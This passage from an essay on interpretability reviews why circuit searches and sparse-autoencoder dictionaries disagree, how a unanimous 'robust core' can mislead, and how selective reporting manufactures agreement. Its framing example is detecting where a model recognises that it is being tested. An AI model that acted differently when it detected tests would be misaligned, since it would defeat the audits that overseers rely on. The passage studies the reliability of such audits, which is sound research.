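That average includes 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, which all led to the same statement. Random circuits of those sizes also led to it, because they touch every component in the model, so this agreement provides no evidence. For circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, the original statements differed in 34% to 58% of same-size pairs.

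The searches do find something real. At fixed size, statements from discovered circuits differed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. This advantage comes from circuits of up to 200 connections. Above that size, random circuits agree more often because they are spread over the whole model.

All of these settings belong to one family of methods, which mostly use gradients to estimate the effect of patching a connection. The comparison also covers only one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on another model. The 73.2% therefore shows that an analyst can get a different answer within one kind of method, not how often a circuit search would disagree with a probe or a dictionary.

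### Circuits that work and circuits that don't

Other studies also find low overlap, but some of their circuits barely reproduce the behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) searched for circuits in three models on three tasks. When they redrew the prompts at random from the same set, pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. Some of this variation comes from the network itself, since even the exactly calculated effect of a connection in GPT-2 small typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. A fast approximation made the relative variation larger.

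They also changed the search settings on a version of Llama and compared each circuit with the most typical one. The overlap fell as low as 7% on the indirect-object task, but those circuits had only 3 to 12 connections. They gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so there is no particular reason to expect them to match each other. The 9% overlap on a task about completing years is more worrying, because both circuits matched the full model on about 80% of prompts.

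*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs for finding circuits on five Pythia models. ACDC removes connections one after another and keeps those whose removal changes the output. EAP-IG estimates every connection's importance from gradients and keeps the highest-scoring ones. At equal size, their circuits overlapped by 60% in the smallest model and 28% in the largest, far more than the roughly 18% and 1% expected from random circuits of those sizes. But in the largest model, ACDC's circuits answered 88% of prompts correctly and EAP-IG's only 2%. Hudson would advise testing each method before comparing them, which would have ruled out EAP-IG's circuits for that model.

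### Why several circuits can fit one behaviour

Circuits can also differ when they all work perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first" and accept either.

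The networks were small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit. In one with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 different circuits gave the right answer every time. On average, these circuits could each be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 consistent ways. When the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one explanation.

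Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models have far more neurons than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so it is hard to know how many circuits they have for any one behaviour.

More data would reduce ordinary noise, but even unlimited data would not remove this kind of non-uniqueness. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that either can make results unstable. If non-uniqueness is the cause, two methods can find different circuits without either being wrong, as long as each circuit is presented only as sufficient for the behaviour.

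Agreement is also harder to interpret when many circuits work perfectly. If two searches return the same circuit out of 85 that do, the searches probably share a rule for choosing between circuits, such as preferring the smallest. Their agreement is then evidence about that rule and doesn't show that the network uses that circuit rather than one of the other 84.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter to people who only want to predict or control a network. Someone who wants to stop a model from recognising tests could use any circuit whose removal has that effect. But uniqueness does matter to an auditor who has to state where the recognition happens.

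### Different circuits, one computation

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits with different connections can carry out the same computation. Their models had to copy a sequence. After "A B C D" and some other words, the prompt repeats "A B C" and the model should write "D". The researchers ran ACDC separately on prompts made of rarer and more common words, using three new prompt samples per condition, and obtained 75 circuits.

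In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped by only 37%, but repeated searches within one band overlapped by only 39%, so word frequency made little difference to the overlap. Connections that appeared for only one band kept 81% to 97% of their benefit on the others. When the researchers transplanted activations from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, the four larger models gave the transplanted answer at least 94% of the time.

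To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small models to follow two rules, copying a word from the prompt or recalling one from a memorised table. A cue indicated which rule applied. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

This is good evidence that two circuits can do the same thing even when they overlap little. But it may not explain Mahale's results, because Makou and colleagues mainly varied the prompts, while Mahale varied the search.

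Mahale tested whether the circuits all carried out one computation by recording which prompts each circuit answered correctly. If they did, they should tend to succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60.3% of prompts, but their agreement was almost zero after correcting for chance ($\kappa = 0.015$). Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

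That conclusion is too strong. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would give, and guesses don't agree beyond chance. The largest circuits were right on about 95% of prompts, and their $\kappa$ was still below 0.05, which means that their few mistakes fell on different prompts. But circuits that share a computation can still make different mistakes if each lacks a different small part of it. Transplanting activations between Mahale's better circuits would test more directly whether they share a computation.

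### Feature dictionaries from different random starts

The random numbers that a feature dictionary starts training from affect which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only these starting numbers. They then matched each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, making the pairs as similar overall as possible. They did this twice, once comparing the directions that detect features and once comparing the directions that rebuild activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each comparison.

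The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the dictionaries were larger. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. The shared proportion fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. An older type of dictionary was more consistent than the newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

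A feature with a good label may not reappear in another dictionary. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. Many apparently meaningful features go missing in this way, so the absence of a "being tested" feature from a second dictionary is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent tests.

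Later work makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another dictionary, but most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Most of the dictionaries' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions came from the stable features. The unstable ones were more often about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

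Even the unstable features were not just noise. Although they did not match individually, those from one dictionary together covered much the same region of activation space as those from another.

Dictionaries can also perform alike without containing the same features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token dictionary, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. The paper proves that the features will eventually match if both dictionaries have the same training goal, the data are representative, training finds the best solution, and there is only one best solution apart from the order of the features.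 The equivalent of that last condition can easily fail for circuits, as the XOR networks show.

Some of the disagreement comes from using a cut-off to turn scores into lists. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) mapped how features in one layer of a small Pythia model affect features in the next, then tried to translate the map from one pair of dictionaries to another. Translating each feature into a single counterpart recovered 22% of the map, and using a combination of several recovered 57%. On the features active in the original dictionaries, combinations recovered 85%, but this fell to 47% when Li counted only features that were also active in the new dictionaries. Most of the loss came from features just below the activation cut-off.

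Circuit searches have the same problem. Makou and colleagues found that connections unique to one condition tended to rank near or below the cut-off on an independent measure of importance. Two searches could therefore score a connection almost equally and still disagree about whether it belongs in the circuit. Comparing the scores as well as the lists of included connections would reveal these cases.

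### What to do when methods disagree

All of these comparisons are between two or more circuits or between two or more dictionaries. Comparing a circuit with a dictionary is harder because the results are in different "languages" and people need further assumptions to compare them at all. In a discussion of conflicting evidence, Stegenga calls such evidence incongruous, and distinguishes it from inconsistent evidence, where one method supports a claim and another supports its opposite.

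Two methods contradict each other if one locates a behavior mainly in early layers and the other mainly in late layers, but a list of attention heads can't be compared directly with a list of features. Suppose a circuit search picks out a head in layer 9, while a feature dictionary for layer 7 contains a feature that seems to represent a repeated name. The results fit together if the head reads that feature, and may conflict if it reads something else. Neither list shows what the head reads, so a further experiment is needed.

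The dispute over influenza showed that an argument from agreement doesn't help when methods conflict. Stegenga adds that scientists then have to decide which evidence is most relevant, without a general rule for doing so. The British health department faced this problem when it had to choose masks for an influenza pandemic. It would need expensive fitted masks if the virus spread through the air, but surgical masks would be enough if it spread by contact. The department wrote in its guideline that the "balance of evidence" favoured contact and large droplets, but didn't explain how the evidence was weighed.

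The most reliable evidence is not always the most relevant. Tests on planted rules are carefully controlled but may reveal little about what a large model learned by itself. A circuit search on that model examines this directly, but the method is less reliable. A researcher who gets conflicting results from the two can't resolve the conflict by counting how many methods support each result.

People can resolve particular conflicts without a general rule. They can check whether each circuit reproduces the behaviour, whether the methods were used to answer the same question, and whether the difference lies close to a cut-off. They can also change one setting at a time until the results match, which is roughly how Nanninga traced mesosomes to the fixative. Finding an artifact this way can teach people more than agreement would have.

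### Trusting only the common core

Another proposal is to trust only the "robust core" that all the methods find. One of Mechanistic Validity's two main examples is the set of attention heads that Wang's manual analysis, ACDC and EAP-IG all find for the indirect-object task.

ACDC works by patching, EAP-IG approximates it, and the manual analysis also relied heavily on patching and ablation. Under the site's rule about variants of patching, much of this agreement should therefore count as repetition.

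The core may also be too small to work. In Makou's experiments, the connections that ACDC found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of a full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest figure in the largest model. The connections it found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. We should expect this if a network has spare routes. When either of two connections would do, one search keeps the first and another keeps the second, so a core limited to connections found by every search contains neither.

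A more serious danger is that every method includes the same wrong component. Suppose an attention head produces the same output for every prompt, and later layers depend on it. The head carries no information about who receives the drink, but setting its output to zero makes the model's answer worse, so every method that ablates with zeros will include it. Replacing the head's output with its average across prompts would change nothing, because the output never varies, and would show that the head doesn't belong in the circuit.

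Patching can cause different methods to miss the same component. If the clean and corrupted prompts have the same format, an attention head that responds only to the format behaves identically in both. Swapping its activity between them has no effect, so every method that uses those prompts will leave it out, even if the model can't do the task without it.

An invented example shows how shared mistakes affect the core. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Suppose 10 carry the relevant information and 4 others have the constant output just described. Each method has an 80% chance of finding each relevant head and a 10% chance of wrongly including each of the remaining 130, and it always includes the 4 constant heads. Apart from those 4, the methods' mistakes are independent.

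| Heads kept | Relevant heads | Chance mistakes | Shared mistakes | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those one method finds | 8.0 | 13.0 | 4 | 32% |
| Those at least two of three methods find | 9.0 | 3.6 | 4 | 54% |
| Those all three methods find | 5.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 55% |
| Those all ten methods find | 1.1 | 0.0 | 4 | 21% |

Requiring all methods to agree removes chance mistakes but none of the mistakes the methods share. With ten methods, it also removes nearly all the relevant heads, and most of the remaining "robust" core is wrong. Keeping the heads that two of three methods find produces a list about as accurate as the unanimous core, with almost twice as many relevant heads.

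Real results can depend on the ablation method in a similar way. When Makou and colleagues ablated by substituting activity from corrupted prompts, all five models seemed to show a small specialisation. Connections peculiar to one band helped more on that band, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage almost disappeared with zeros, but zeros damaged the larger models so badly that there was little left to measure. Average activity did less damage, and with it the advantage was not statistically significant in any model. The apparent specialisation may therefore have come from the ablation method, even though it appeared in all five models. The connections common to all conditions also stopped working in the three largest models when the researchers used averages.

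The choice affects Wang's original circuit too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, showed that how well the circuit seems to reproduce the model's behaviour depends heavily on how researchers ablate everything outside it. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components, an easier test to pass. In Makou's experiments, keeping all of a component's outgoing connections, instead of only those in the core, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A core that looks complete as a list of heads may therefore lack many necessary connections.

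### Choosing which agreement to report

Researchers can also produce agreement by accident if they try several methods and report only the ones that match. Among three yes-or-no verdicts, at least two always match, so reporting that two of the three match adds no information beyond the verdict they share.

More detailed results offer less protection against selective reporting than one might expect. In Mahale's data, two settings chosen at random lead to the same statement 27% of the time. Given the shares of the nine statements, an analyst who tries three settings has about a 62% chance of finding at least one matching pair, and one who tries five has a 96% chance. If an analyst tries five and reports only the matching pair, readers will think a fairly unlikely event occurred when it was almost certain.

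This can happen without dishonesty. An analyst who gets an odd result might reasonably suspect a bad setting, change it, and stop looking for faults once the result matches an earlier one. Mahale compares this to a problem that Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn described in psychology in 2011, where researchers who don't disclose their analysis choices can make almost anything look significant.

The usual remedies are to choose the methods before seeing any results and to report every run, including failed ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard recommend repeating a search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80%. Mahale proposes that a company should list all the defensible settings, publish the program that turns circuits into statements, and report what share of the settings lead to the most common statement.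 The most lenient standard in the study would require a share of 80%, but the share for the indirect-object task was 41.1%.

Reporting that share would make disagreement harder to hide. But the company would choose which settings count as defensible, and it could raise the share by leaving out those that disagree. If every listed setting used the same ablation, the share might reach 100% even though the resulting statement was false.
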